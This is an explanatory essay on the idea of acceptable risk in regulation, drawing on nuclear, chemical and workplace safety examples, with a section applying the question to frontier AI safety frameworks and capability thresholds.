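# Acceptable risk as a choice among options

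## The question "How safe is safe enough?"

Acceptable risk is a term from the regulation of dangerous technology. No dam, drug or power station is perfectly safe, and making one safer costs money or makes it less useful, so somebody has to decide when it is safe enough. In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers, psychologists and economists began to study that decision as a subject in its own right. One of the central works is a report that five American researchers wrote in 1980 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses the country's reactors. It concluded that people accept options, along with the risks those options carry, so no single level of risk is acceptable in every case. Governments and companies now have to decide how safe is safe enough for artificial intelligence.

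### Hazard, risk and expected loss

Regulators distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which mean the same thing in everyday speech. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out its method in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). The document defines a hazard as the potential for harm in a thing's own properties, and a risk as the chance that the hazard will harm someone, or something people value, in a specified way. A tank of flammable liquid is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on the amount of liquid, the type of tank, and who works beside it.

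Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist and the first author of the 1980 report, uses the word "hazard" more loosely. In *Risk*, a guide he wrote for a committee of the US National Research Council, he defines it as any activity or technology that produces a risk, and adds that hazards often produce benefits too. His example is a car accident in which someone who needs food drives to the shops, loses control, hits another car head-on, suffers a head injury and dies. A bus service would have broken this chain of events early, and warning signs, a barrier between the lanes, a seat belt or a quick ambulance could each have broken it later. These measures differ in price and in what people have to do, which is one reason the size of a risk seldom determines what to do about it.

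To state a risk, one needs at least the probability of the harm and its severity. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards. They prefer it to the broader definition in the general management standard ISO 31000, where risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives and can include good outcomes. Only the narrower definition is relevant here.

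Multiplying probability by severity, and adding up the results over everything that might go wrong, gives the expected loss:

expected loss = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

Here each p is the probability of one outcome in a year, and each s is its severity, in units such as deaths or money. An accident that happens once in ten years on average and kills one person has an expected loss of 0.1 deaths a year, and so does one that happens once in ten thousand years and kills a thousand.

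People disagree about whether two risks with the same expected loss are equally bad, and expected loss cannot settle the question. Suppose 10,000 people live around a chemical plant, and each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill them all. Suppose 10,000 people in another town each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance a year of being electrocuted at home. The individual risk, meaning the chance that a particular person dies in a given year, is the same in both places, and so is the expected loss, at 0.1 deaths a year. But the second town will lose about one resident a decade, while the first will almost certainly lose nobody for thousands of years, and then an explosion may kill everyone there at once.

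HSE uses the term "societal risk" for this second kind of danger, the death of many people in a single event. It is part of a wider class of societal concerns, typically raised by nuclear power, railways and genetically modified organisms. A regulator who looked only at individual risk would miss several features of such dangers. People find them hard to gauge by intuition and tend to want them regulated more strictly. The benefits often go to one group and the risk to another, and a disaster can destroy trust in the institutions that were supposed to prevent it.

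In British usage, a "tolerable" risk is one that society will live with for some benefit, confident that somebody is properly controlling it. HSE insists that this does not make the risk "acceptable", since many people might still object to having it imposed on them. American writers of the 1970s mostly used "acceptable" for both.

### Reactors, chemicals and drugs

Legislators created the problem by requiring safety without setting a numerical limit on risk. After the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children, the US Congress in 1962 required drug makers to prove that a product was effective as well as safe, which meant considering benefit alongside risk. In the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to act against chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk", but left the agency to work out how much risk was unreasonable.

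Congress had treated nuclear power the same way two decades earlier. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety but did not define it. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the NRC published in 2025, describes how regulators dealt with this omission. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, told Congress in a letter that its approach was to recognise every accident that could release dangerous radioactivity, design and run the reactor so that the probability of such an accident fell to "an acceptable minimum", and contain whatever got out. Nobody could yet calculate that minimum. Engineers assumed pessimistic accidents, built several layers of protection against them, and judged whether the result involved "undue risk". Every licence accepted some residual risk, the risk that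 remained after all the safeguards, but the engineers did not quantify it.

Proposals for a numerical limit followed. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested limiting the frequency of accidents according to their size, measured by the amount of radioactive iodine released. An accident twice as large could happen at most about half as often. In 1973 the American regulatory staff proposed that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of operation per reactor. They defined a serious accident as one that exceeded the radiation doses in the rules for choosing reactor sites. Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, proposed the same frequency but defined a serious accident as one with consequences like the crash of a mid-sized airliner. The same figure thus applied to different events,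 and a frequency limit means little without a specified severity.

Until 1975 there was also no method for checking whether a reactor met such a target. The Reactor Safety Study of that year supplied one by estimating the probabilities and consequences of accidents at American plants. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within two months the advisory committee recommended that the NRC consider setting quantitative safety goals. It conceded that the estimates were uncertain and that decisions would often depend on engineering judgement, but it thought numbers would provide a yardstick for that judgement. A presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry both told the agency to state its safety philosophy more clearly. The NRC answered that it was ready to write an explicit policy, including on the trade between safety and cost.

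Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) wrote *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* mainly at Decision Research, a small institute in Oregon, under an NRC-funded subcontract from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic were psychologists at the institute, and their co-authors Ralph Keeney and Stephen Derby were decision analysts. They described the choice of an acceptable risk as often the weak or missing link in managing a hazard. Regulators could estimate risks and enforce rules, but they lacked a defensible way of getting from the estimate to the rule. The authors blamed that lack for indecision, inconsistency and general dissatisfaction. They sorted the available methods into professional judgement, precedent and formal analysis, and asked how far a regulator could trust each. In 1981 the same five published the argument as a book, *Acceptable Risk*.

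Suppose a country spends $140,000 for each life saved by highway construction and $5 million for each life saved by radiation protection. The money that prevents one radiation death could instead prevent about 35 road deaths. If a life is worth the same whatever the cause of death, this spending is inconsistent, and moving some of the money from radiation protection to highway construction would save more lives at no extra cost.

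A gap between the two prices does not prove a mistake, because a higher figure for radiation may partly reflect what people want. They choose to drive, while few choose to live near a reactor, and they may be willing to pay more to avoid a death from radiation, or to avoid many deaths at once. The advisory committee took a similar view when it drew up trial safety goals in October 1980. It suggested spending up to $1 million to avert a delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to avert an early death in a reactor accident, gave a little extra weight to rare accidents that killed many people, and observed that society might be willing to pay more for reactor safety than for many other things. But a gap of 35 to 1 that no one had deliberately chosen would be hard to defend as policy, and complaints about such imbalances continued after the period. Zeckhauser and Viscusi, in *Risk within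 Reason*, warned that without a correction the country would keep paying too much for smaller gains in health than it could achieve.

### Two answers

One answer is to find the level of risk that society tolerates and hold every activity to it. The other is to compare the benefits, costs and risks of the available options in each case, and accept whatever risk comes with the best one.

The engineer Chauncey Starr was an influential early advocate of a single standard for acceptable risk. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, published in *Science* in 1969, he argued that society had already arrived at acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and its accidental deaths through trial, error and correction, and that an analyst could work out the balance from the historical record. A single standard appeals to regulators because it treats industries alike, gives designers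 a target in advance, and does not have to be argued over again for every plant.

Fischhoff and colleagues took the second view. They argued that the choice depends on the available alternatives and on people's values and beliefs, so "no single all-purpose number" expresses acceptable risk for a society.

In practice the two answers mix. When the advisory committee needed a ceiling for the cancer deaths that a nuclear plant might cause, it used coal as a comparison. By the estimates it used, pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, roughly what a large reactor generates in a year. For the same amount of electricity, the committee set nuclear power a ceiling of 10 deaths and a goal of fewer than two. A regulator would apply the ceiling as a fixed limit, but the committee chose it by comparing nuclear power with coal. If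 coal had been cleaner, the committee's reasoning would have produced a stricter limit for the same reactors.

### The question reaches AI

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and do research across many fields. These companies and their regulators worry most about societal risks in the sense above, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, a large attack on computer networks, or a system escaping its operators' control.

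Since September 2023 these companies have been publishing safety frameworks, policies that describe how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found twelve published frameworks when it compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most such commitments began as voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

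Most frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model requires stated safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as "if-then" logic, in which the developer adds certain protections if tests find that a model has a certain dangerous ability. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits to not releasing such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", it requires safeguards during development.

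A capability threshold describes a hazard more than a risk. Even if we know that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, we do not know how many people will try, how many will succeed, or how many would die. Ziosi and colleagues list developers' use of such thresholds in place of risk acceptance criteria as one of the field's open problems. In ordinary risk management, an organisation sets these criteria beforehand and then compares its risk estimates with them. The developers' frameworks still need a criterion for acceptable risk. In the version METR quoted, Anthropic intends its safeguards to reduce risk "to acceptable levels", and OpenAI's policy uses "sufficiently minimize" for the same purpose. Like "adequate protection" in 1954, neither phrase specifies how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues ask what the acceptable level is, and report that there is no established mechanism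 for validating a developer's answer before it releases a model.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Under the proposal, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on the limits among themselves and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman justified both the limits and continuing to build AI by their belief that it should strengthen people and leave them in control. Such limits would restrict what a system can do, but how much risk remained, and whether it was worth taking, would depend on the safeguards and on the other options open to the companies and the public.

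## Why people accept options and not risks

Fischhoff and colleagues treat acceptable risk as a problem of choosing between options. They divide the decision into five steps. The decision maker sets the objectives, lists the options (which can include doing nothing), works out the possible consequences of each option and how likely they are, judges how good or bad those consequences would be, and compares the options to pick the best. Risk comes in at the third step, as one kind of consequence alongside cost, convenience, jobs and anything else the objectives cover.

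A family buys a house on a flood plain because it is cheap and close to a school. The family has accepted the house, and a risk of flooding came with it. The purchase does not show that they find a flood risk of that size acceptable. They would have bought an equally cheap house near the same school on higher ground if one had been for sale, and they would have refused the flood risk if someone had offered it with nothing in return.

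The 1980 report makes the same two points in general terms. People accept an option as a whole, including its costs, benefits and risks. Whether they accept it depends on the situation, so a risk of a given size can be acceptable in one decision and unacceptable in another. Fischhoff and his co-authors keep the phrase "acceptable risk" only as shorthand for the risk that comes with the most acceptable option in a particular decision. That risk need not be small, or even the smallest available. Someone might reasonably choose the riskiest option if its other consequences were good enough.

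In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the nuclear risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick (1981) also argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person takes a risk only for the benefits that come with it. People had argued about acceptable risk for so long and with so little success, they wrote, that they might be asking the wrong question. Even a risk that brings a benefit is unacceptable if another option offers the same benefit at less risk, or if a small expense would reduce the risk. Kaplan and Garrick argued that the decision maker should pick the option with the best mix of cost, benefit and risk, and call the risk of that option acceptable. The risks of all the other options are then unacceptable, "even if smaller".

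That last step is stronger than necessary. When two options are almost equally good, it is odd to call the risk of the slightly worse one unacceptable. Fischhoff and colleagues avoid this by speaking of the *most* acceptable option, which allows for others that are nearly as good.

### Options K, L and M

The 1980 report illustrates the argument with options labelled K, L and M, which differ in cost and risk. Suppose a company has to choose between two plant designs that are otherwise alike. Design K costs $9 million, and one person can be expected to die in accidents over the plant's lifetime. Design L costs $3 million, and four people can be expected to die.

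Choosing K over L means paying an extra $6 million to prevent three deaths, or $2 million for each. If v is the amount, in millions of dollars, that the decision maker would pay to prevent one death, the total burden of each design is:

K: 9 + v

L: 3 + 4v

The two are equal when v is 2. Anyone who would pay less than $2 million to prevent a death should choose L and accept four expected deaths, and anyone who would pay more should choose K and accept one.

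Now an engineer invents design M, which costs $2 million and has 0.8 expected deaths. M is cheaper and safer than the other two designs, so everybody should choose it, whatever value they put on preventing a death. Before M, some people accepted four expected deaths and others accepted one. Now neither is acceptable to anyone, although nobody's values have changed.

Tests later show that the engineer was wrong about M, which has five expected deaths. M is still the cheapest design, but L now prevents one death compared with M for an extra $1 million. The table shows which design each of three people with different values would choose at each stage, and how many expected deaths they would accept by choosing it.

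| Amount the person would pay to prevent one death | Choice between K and L | After M appears, with 0.8 expected deaths | After tests show that M has 5 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | L, 4 deaths | M, 0.8 deaths | M, 5 deaths |
| $1.5 million | L, 4 deaths | M, 0.8 deaths | L, 4 deaths |
| $3 million | K, 1 death | M, 0.8 deaths | K, 1 death |

The choices in the table depend on values, alternatives and beliefs. Values differ from row to row. The second column of choices differs from the first because of a new alternative, and the third differs from the second because of a new belief about M. The person in the top row accepts four expected deaths, then 0.8, then five, while placing the same value on a life each time. This person has no fixed level of tolerable risk that an observer could infer from those three figures.

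### Four simple rules

People often propose applying a rule instead of comparing the options. The 1980 report rejects four such rules: allow no risk, make everything as safe as possible, set a maximum probability of harm, and pay up to a fixed price for each life saved.

A rule of no risk is useless when every option carries some risk, which is nearly always the case. If a regulator bans a pesticide because it might cause cancer, farmers will switch to another pesticide or lose part of the crop, and either may harm somebody's health or income. The rule seems workable only as long as the regulator ignores what farmers would do without the pesticide. Applied to the plant, the rule excludes K, L and M and doesn't identify an alternative.

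The rule of making everything as safe as possible fails for a different reason. Engineers can almost always add another barrier, sensor or inspection, and the rule gives them no reason to stop before the money runs out. Engineers following it would choose K over L whether K cost $9 million or $900 million. Most people who use the phrase mean as safe as possible at a reasonable cost, but somebody still has to answer the original question of how much it is reasonable to pay for a given reduction in risk.

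A maximum probability gives designers a clear point at which to stop reducing risk, and is easy to write into a regulation. But it doesn't account for a project's costs or benefits. Suppose the regulator allows an accident risk equivalent to at most two expected deaths per plant. K passes and L fails, however much money L would save. When M becomes available, with 0.8 expected deaths, K still passes, so a company that had already drawn up plans for K could build it even though M is cheaper and safer.

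Some regulators also use a probability in the opposite way, treating any risk below it as too small to bother with, or *de minimis*. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, an article with the same title as the book, objected that one should not consider a technology's risks apart from its benefits. Even a one-in-a-million chance of death is not worth taking if the product is useless, or if a part costing a few cents would remove the danger.

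Any limit of this kind also assumes that risks can be ranked on a single scale. Kaplan and Garrick thought this a minor problem compared with the neglect of costs and benefits. They describe a risk by a curve that shows the probability of at least a given amount of damage, and the curves for two designs can cross. Suppose that one reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of an accident that kills at least one person, and a 1 in 10 million chance of one that kills at least a thousand. For another reactor, the chances are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The first is more likely to kill someone, but the second is more likely to kill at least a thousand people, so neither is riskier overall. An analyst can reduce each curve to one number by weighting the different levels of damage, but Kaplan and Garrick warned that this loses a great deal of information. They wondered whether it would be better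 to show the decision maker both sets of curves, say how much more the preferred design costs, and ask whether it is worth the extra money.

The fixed price per life is the best of the four, because a regulator who uses it does compare options. With a price of $1.5 million, the regulator would choose L, switch to M when it appeared, and return to L after the tests. But the calculation covers only money and the number of deaths. It leaves out injuries and illnesses, whether the victims agreed to the risk or never heard of it, whether the people at risk get any of the benefit, and whether the deaths come from many separate accidents or a single disaster.

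Kaplan and Garrick also question the price itself by asking what else the money could do. If the extra cost of a safer reactor would prevent far more deaths when spent on car safety or drinking water, the money may be better spent there. A price set years ago is right only if it still matches what the money can achieve elsewhere. An analyst could correct the rule by updating the price and adding a value for each missing consequence, but this would turn a simple rule into a formal analysis, with all the work and disputes that involves.

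### How the definition of a problem can settle the answer

Someone has to define the decision before anyone can take the five steps. Fischhoff and colleagues found that this definition is often the controlling factor. The decision may depend on which options and consequences people consider, what kinds of uncertainty they acknowledge, and how they define their key terms. Fischhoff and colleagues think some of the most bitter political disputes about risk are really about definitions.

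The list of options has the most obvious effect on which risk is accepted. Suppose the plant will bring benefits worth $8 million whichever design the company uses, and a regulator values preventing a death at $1.5 million. Before M appears, the burden of L is $9 million and that of K is $10.5 million. Both exceed the benefits, so the best decision is to build nothing. But if the company submits only the two designs and asks the regulator to choose between them, the regulator will choose L and accept its four expected deaths. This happens even though every figure in the analysis is correct, because the company left the option of building nothing off the list.

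Comparisons between industries work the same way. The NRC's advisory committee based its ceiling for reactors on a comparison with coal. It could instead have compared reactors with insulating houses so that people need less electricity, and reactors would probably have looked much worse.

The definition of "risk" can matter just as much. Imagine a mine with 1,000 workers, of whom four die in accidents each year. The owners install machines that let 500 workers dig the same amount of coal, and deaths fall to three a year. Measured by deaths per ton, the mine is 25 per cent safer, but each remaining worker's chance of dying rises from 4 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000 a year. The owners can use the accident records to show that the machines improved safety, and the union can use the same records to show that they made it worse. The choice of measure depends on whether the aim is to produce coal with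 fewer deaths or to protect the individual miner, which is a question of values.

Uncertainty also enters the definition when an analyst decides which accidents to include. Schaerlaekens (2025), in *Can the Theory of Risk Evaluation and Management Be Applied to Land-use Safety Planning?*, compared how different countries and regions decide what to allow near hazardous sites. In some places, accidents with very large effects and very small probabilities dominate the assessment, while in others planners leave them out because they do not consider them credible. Two planners could therefore disagree about whether to permit housing beside the same chemical works, even if they agreed on every probability.

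The choice also depends on the default, which is what happens if nobody can prove whether a design is safe. Suppose half the experts believe design M has 0.8 expected deaths, half believe it has five, and no further test is possible before the deadline. If the law lets a company build unless the regulator can show that the design is dangerous, the company will build M. If the company has to show that the design is safe, it will have to choose K or L, even though the evidence is the same. No default is neutral, since even waiting for more research is an option that leaves people living with whatever the new plant would have replaced.

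These examples reveal a problem with the definition of acceptable risk. If the acceptable risk is the one that comes with the best option on the list, a company or an agency can make almost any risk acceptable by listing only worse alternatives. The definition is therefore only as good as the search for options that precedes it. Fischhoff and colleagues recognised this problem, and advised repeating analyses to take in the criticism they provoke and involving the public constructively in the process. They added that even leading experts may understand a new hazard incompletely, and that people outside the profession may know things about it that the experts do not. People who live near a proposed plant might also raise an option that the company left out, such as not building it.

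### Three claims of different strength

The claim that people accept options, not risks, can be read in several ways, and some readings are much better supported than others.

In its most modest form, the claim that people accept options and not risks is a point about words. A mountaineer who says "I accept the risk" means that she is going to climb, knowing what could happen to her. We could just as well say that she accepts the climb and the risk comes with it. People may still resent a risk itself, or think it unfair, even when they have no choice to make. But the definition works well for making decisions. Because it is a definition, evidence cannot refute it, and a regulator cannot use it to determine what to do.

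Fischhoff and colleagues go further and deny that any single all-purpose number expresses acceptable risk for a society. The K, L and M example supports them if the number is meant to be the level of risk that people accept, because the same person, with the same values, accepts different levels as the options and the facts change.

The example does not rule out a universal ceiling. Nobody in the table accepts more than five expected deaths, so a limit of ten would not have changed any choice. We need a different kind of case to rule one out. A patient who will certainly die without an operation may sensibly agree to one that kills three patients in ten, but no regulator would let a factory expose each of its workers to the same chance of death. A ceiling high enough to allow the operation would therefore be too high to protect the workers. Separate limits for surgery and for factories would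 avoid this problem, but they would not be universal, and they would differ because the alternatives differ.

The example also does not rule out a universal price for preventing a death, since each person in the table applies one price throughout. The objection to such a price is that people disagree about what it should be and care about more than the number of deaths. Fischhoff and colleagues add that people may not have settled values on new and complicated questions, and that their answers can depend on how a question is worded. A price derived from those answers would also be unstable.

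Government practice is consistent with the view that there is no universal number for acceptable risk, though it is weaker evidence than it looks. Schaerlaekens reports that the levels of risk land-use planners regard as acceptable vary widely between countries and between sectors. If people accept options rather than risks, we should expect some variation, because countries with different amounts of spare land have different options. But some of it may be inconsistency, like the gap between spending on roads and on radiation protection, and a critic could cite the same variation as a reason to impose a common standard.

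The rest of the argument does not support the much bigger step of advising regulators not to use limits to make decisions. It shows that a limit will sometimes give a worse answer than a full comparison of the options, but not that regulators who attempt full comparisons will do better on the whole. They may be short of time or have to rely on figures from the company that wants the licence, and they might make fewer mistakes with a crude limit.

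Adopting a limit is itself an option. A legislature could apply the five steps by comparing the likely results of holding every plant to a fixed limit for ten years with those of judging each plant separately, and choose the limit because it comes out ahead. Fischhoff and colleagues recommended that legislation give agencies clear, predictable mandates, and that governments build up dependable precedents to make decisions more consistent. Limits are good at providing some of this predictability and consistency. By their argument, however, meeting the limit does not show that a plant's risk is acceptable if nobody has looked at what else could be done.

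### When every option is bad

The best available option may still be terrible. Imagine a town below an old dam that has begun to crack during a storm. Engineers expect 50 deaths if everyone stays and three if the mayor orders an evacuation at night on flooded roads. There is no time for anything else, so the mayor should order the evacuation. By the definition, three expected deaths are the acceptable risk. Many people would find it perverse to say that to the families of the three, especially if the town had put off repairs to the dam for twenty years.

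The definition answers part of the objection. Fischhoff and his co-authors treat acceptable risk as a matter of choosing between alternatives, so calling the three deaths acceptable means only that they come with the best option the mayor has. To choose, the mayor needs to know which option is better, not whether a risk is acceptable absolutely, regardless of the alternatives. Even if someone could prove that a risk of three deaths is absolutely unacceptable, the mayor would still have to order the evacuation, because the alternative is worse.

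If the list of options is complete and includes doing nothing, then by the same reasoning anyone who calls the best option intolerable must either name an option that everyone else has missed or explain why they prefer a worse one. This answers the objection well as far as the choice itself goes, but it is less clear whether the choice is the only thing that matters.

In *The Costs of Tragedy*, the philosopher Nussbaum (2000) distinguishes two questions a person in this position can ask. The "obvious question" is what to do. The "tragic question" is whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis and the five steps both address the obvious question. Nussbaum argues that the tragic question is worth facing even though the answer may not change the decision, because it leads people to think about how to design a society in which such choices arise less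 often. In the town's case, it would lead people to consider the neglected repairs and the other old dams upstream.

A defender of the option view could accept much of this. Looking for better options is itself an option for a decision maker, and design M exists only because an engineer kept looking when K and L were already available. But the mayor cannot learn from a ranking of the options that anyone has been wronged, or that the town owes the families something. The word "acceptable" tends to hide this because it suggests that the matter is closed, so the British term "tolerable" would suit the town's case better.

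People exposed to the same risk may have different options. The company that builds the plant can choose between K and L, while the people who live next door can choose only whether to stay or move. If they cannot afford to move, they may stay whichever design the company picks. They too have accepted their best option, but concluding that the plant's risk is acceptable to them would treat their lack of alternatives as a kind of consent.

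An absolute standard may still be useful when a decision can wait. Somebody has to decide when to stop looking for new options, and ranking the existing ones cannot settle that, because one of them always comes first. If a rule forbade building the plant until a design had no more than one expected death, the engineers would have to look for something better than L. Whether the search was worth the delay would depend on its cost and on the chance of finding an M.

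## What fixed limits are good for

Britain and the United States both use fixed limits to regulate dangerous industries, although a limit can rule out the option that would come out best in a full comparison. Companies in both countries have usually also had to keep reducing the risk below the limit until the next reduction would cost too much.

### Three bands of risk

HSE sorts risks into three bands. It treats risks in the top band as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and rules out the activity unless the company can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to carry on. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable, like the risks people regard as trivial in daily life. In the middle band, a risk is tolerable if the company has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This usually means taking every further precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion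 to the reduction in risk.

| Band | Worker's chance of death in a year | Chance for a member of the public | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 | Between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a practicable measure is available |

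The upper limits are not strict. Someone who worked at the limit for forty years would have about a 1 in 25 chance of dying from the job. HSE set the limits with the hardest activities to control in mind, and most industries have much lower risks. In 1999/2000 about 1 in 13,000 workers died in farming and forestry, 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in services. HSE concedes that the limits rarely affect a decision. Most decisions fall in the middle band, where companies weigh precautions against their cost.

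HSE has a separate criterion for societal risk. It regards the risk from a single industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit comes from a decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. If an explosion that would kill 50 of the 10,000 people living nearby had exactly this probability, the average risk to each neighbour would be only one in a million a year, at the edge of the bottom band.

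HSE is stricter about new housing near chemical works. It advises against most developments where a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of its general limit for the public. HSE explains that refusing permission for unbuilt houses is cheap compared with making changes where people already live, so the limit already reflects a comparison of the alternatives.

The bands began in the regulation of nuclear power stations. When HSE republished them in 1992, it noted that other industries were adopting the approach but need not adopt the same limits. The bands are still in use. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, relies on them, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) places the tolerability of risk "at the heart of our framework". But HSE calls its figures guidelines, not rigid benchmarks.

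### The 0.1 per cent rule

The NRC ended its long search for safety goals with a policy statement in August 1986. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death for an average person living within a mile of it, and no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of dying from cancer for people within ten miles. For accidental deaths:

limit = 0.001 × yearly chance of death from all other accidents

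If other accidents kill 1 American in 2,000 each year, the limit is 0.1 per cent of that risk, or 1 in 2 million. Because the limit is a proportion, it becomes stricter when roads and factories become safer, even if nothing about nuclear power has changed. The NRC thought 0.1 per cent low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason for concern, but it did not say that any higher risk would be significant.

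The statement also includes a comparison of options, under which nuclear power's risk to society should be "comparable to or less than" that of viable competing ways to generate electricity. The NRC's advisory committee was divided over this wording, and some members wanted to require nuclear power to be safer than its competitors.

The goals have never been binding on individual plants. The NRC said they did not replace its regulations and could not be the sole basis for a licence. The advisory committee wanted the staff to use them to judge whether the regulations were adequate, not to judge particular reactors. In 2000 NRC staff described the policy as "not a regulation", though it had influenced how the agency decided whether to demand changes at existing plants. In March 2026 the agency completed Part 53, a new optional licensing route. The agency changed its proposal on health objectives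 before issuing the final version, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. Applicants under Part 53 propose their own risk measures and corresponding objectives, as Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* explains.

### A "safe" level without regard to cost

American judges went further in a case about vinyl chloride, a gas that is used to make plastics and can cause liver cancer. The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit such pollutants with "an ample margin of safety". EPA had based its standard on what control technology could achieve at a reasonable cost, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. In *NRDC v. EPA* (1987), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled that the agency first had to decide what level of emissions was safe, looking only at health. It could consider cost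 and feasibility only when it added the margin. The court left the safe level to the agency and said that "safe" did not have to mean free of risk.

Fischhoff recounts that EPA surveyed the risks Americans face and the standards of other institutions, and found no fixed level that was acceptable in all cases. It concluded that acceptability depended on many things, including the activity's advantages and the risks of the alternatives. Yet the court had told it to set an acceptable level without considering cost. Fischhoff objected that leaving out cost ignores whatever society gains from cheaper production.

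EPA answered in its 1989 rule for benzene, another industrial chemical that causes cancer. The agency presumed that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 was acceptable for the most exposed person. It then tried to bring as many people as possible to 1 in a million or below, taking cost and feasibility into account. Congress preserved this approach when it rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1990. EPA's 1 in 10,000 is roughly 70 times stricter than HSE's limit for the public, which is the same number applied to a single year instead of a lifetime. Spread over 70 years, EPA's figure comes to about 1 in 700,000 a year.

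### The claim not to be exposed

Much of the moral case for limits rests on the fact that the people who bear a risk are often not the people who gain from it. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a gas leak in a factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas over 10,000 neighbours, each of whom will have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means ten, so anyone who only minimises expected deaths will send him. Hansson argues that a rational person could refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

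Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks what can override it. The right cannot be absolute, since anyone could then forbid all driving in their town. But the right isn't overridden just because total benefits exceed total risks. A polluting factory may benefit Sweden as a whole while its neighbors bear the entire health risk and get a small share of the money. After trying several rules, he settles on one that permits exposing a person to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

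A fixed limit enforces part of this idea, because no gain to other people, however large, can justify raising one person's risk above it. But Hansson concedes that theories of rights offer no principled way to decide when a probability is too small to matter, so the number must come from outside his argument. A fair system of risk-taking might not need a number at all.

Fischhoff's version of the options view meets much of Hansson's concern. In his 1994 article he proposed that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for each member of society separately. He thought this better than a limit on the risk at a factory's boundary, because such a limit applies equally to a middle-aged employee who chose a cheap house by the gate and a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory arrived.

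Even so, a limit can protect people whom Fischhoff's test would not. Hansson describes a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Everyone there gains something, so the arrangement could pass Fischhoff's test. A limit on individual risk would not make the arrangement fair, but it would end the most dangerous jobs.

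Limits also protect people whom it would be expensive to protect. Vatn's *A discussion of the acceptable risk problem* gives the example of an old oil platform that its owner will scrap or sell within two years. A new safety system would have little time to prevent an accident, so it may not be worth buying on a cost-benefit calculation, which seems unfair to the crew. A limit would cover them like any other crew. Vatn answers that an analyst can give extra weight to the most exposed workers and still compare the options. That would work, but the crew's protection would then depend on the weight the company chooses.

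Equal limits also have faults. HSE warns that they often lead regulators to judge an activity by unrealistic worst cases, which can alarm the public and impose disproportionate costs. An employer might also meet a limit by regularly replacing workers so that nobody is exposed for long, even though just as many people die. HSE prevents this by calculating the risk to a hypothetical person who stays in the job.

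### Predictability and delegation

A fixed limit gives designers a target in advance. Although Fischhoff opposes a single acceptable level of risk, he points out that once an agency has set one, its technical staff can check compliance without making a political decision in every case. The public can also see how well the agency is protecting them without having to study the technology.

In July 2026 the NRC cited predictability when it proposed dropping "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the American counterpart of ALARP, from its radiation rules. It described the change as a move towards "predominately determinate radiation limits". Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, complained that designers of new reactors were trying to hit "a moving target" because people disagreed about how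 much shielding was reasonable.

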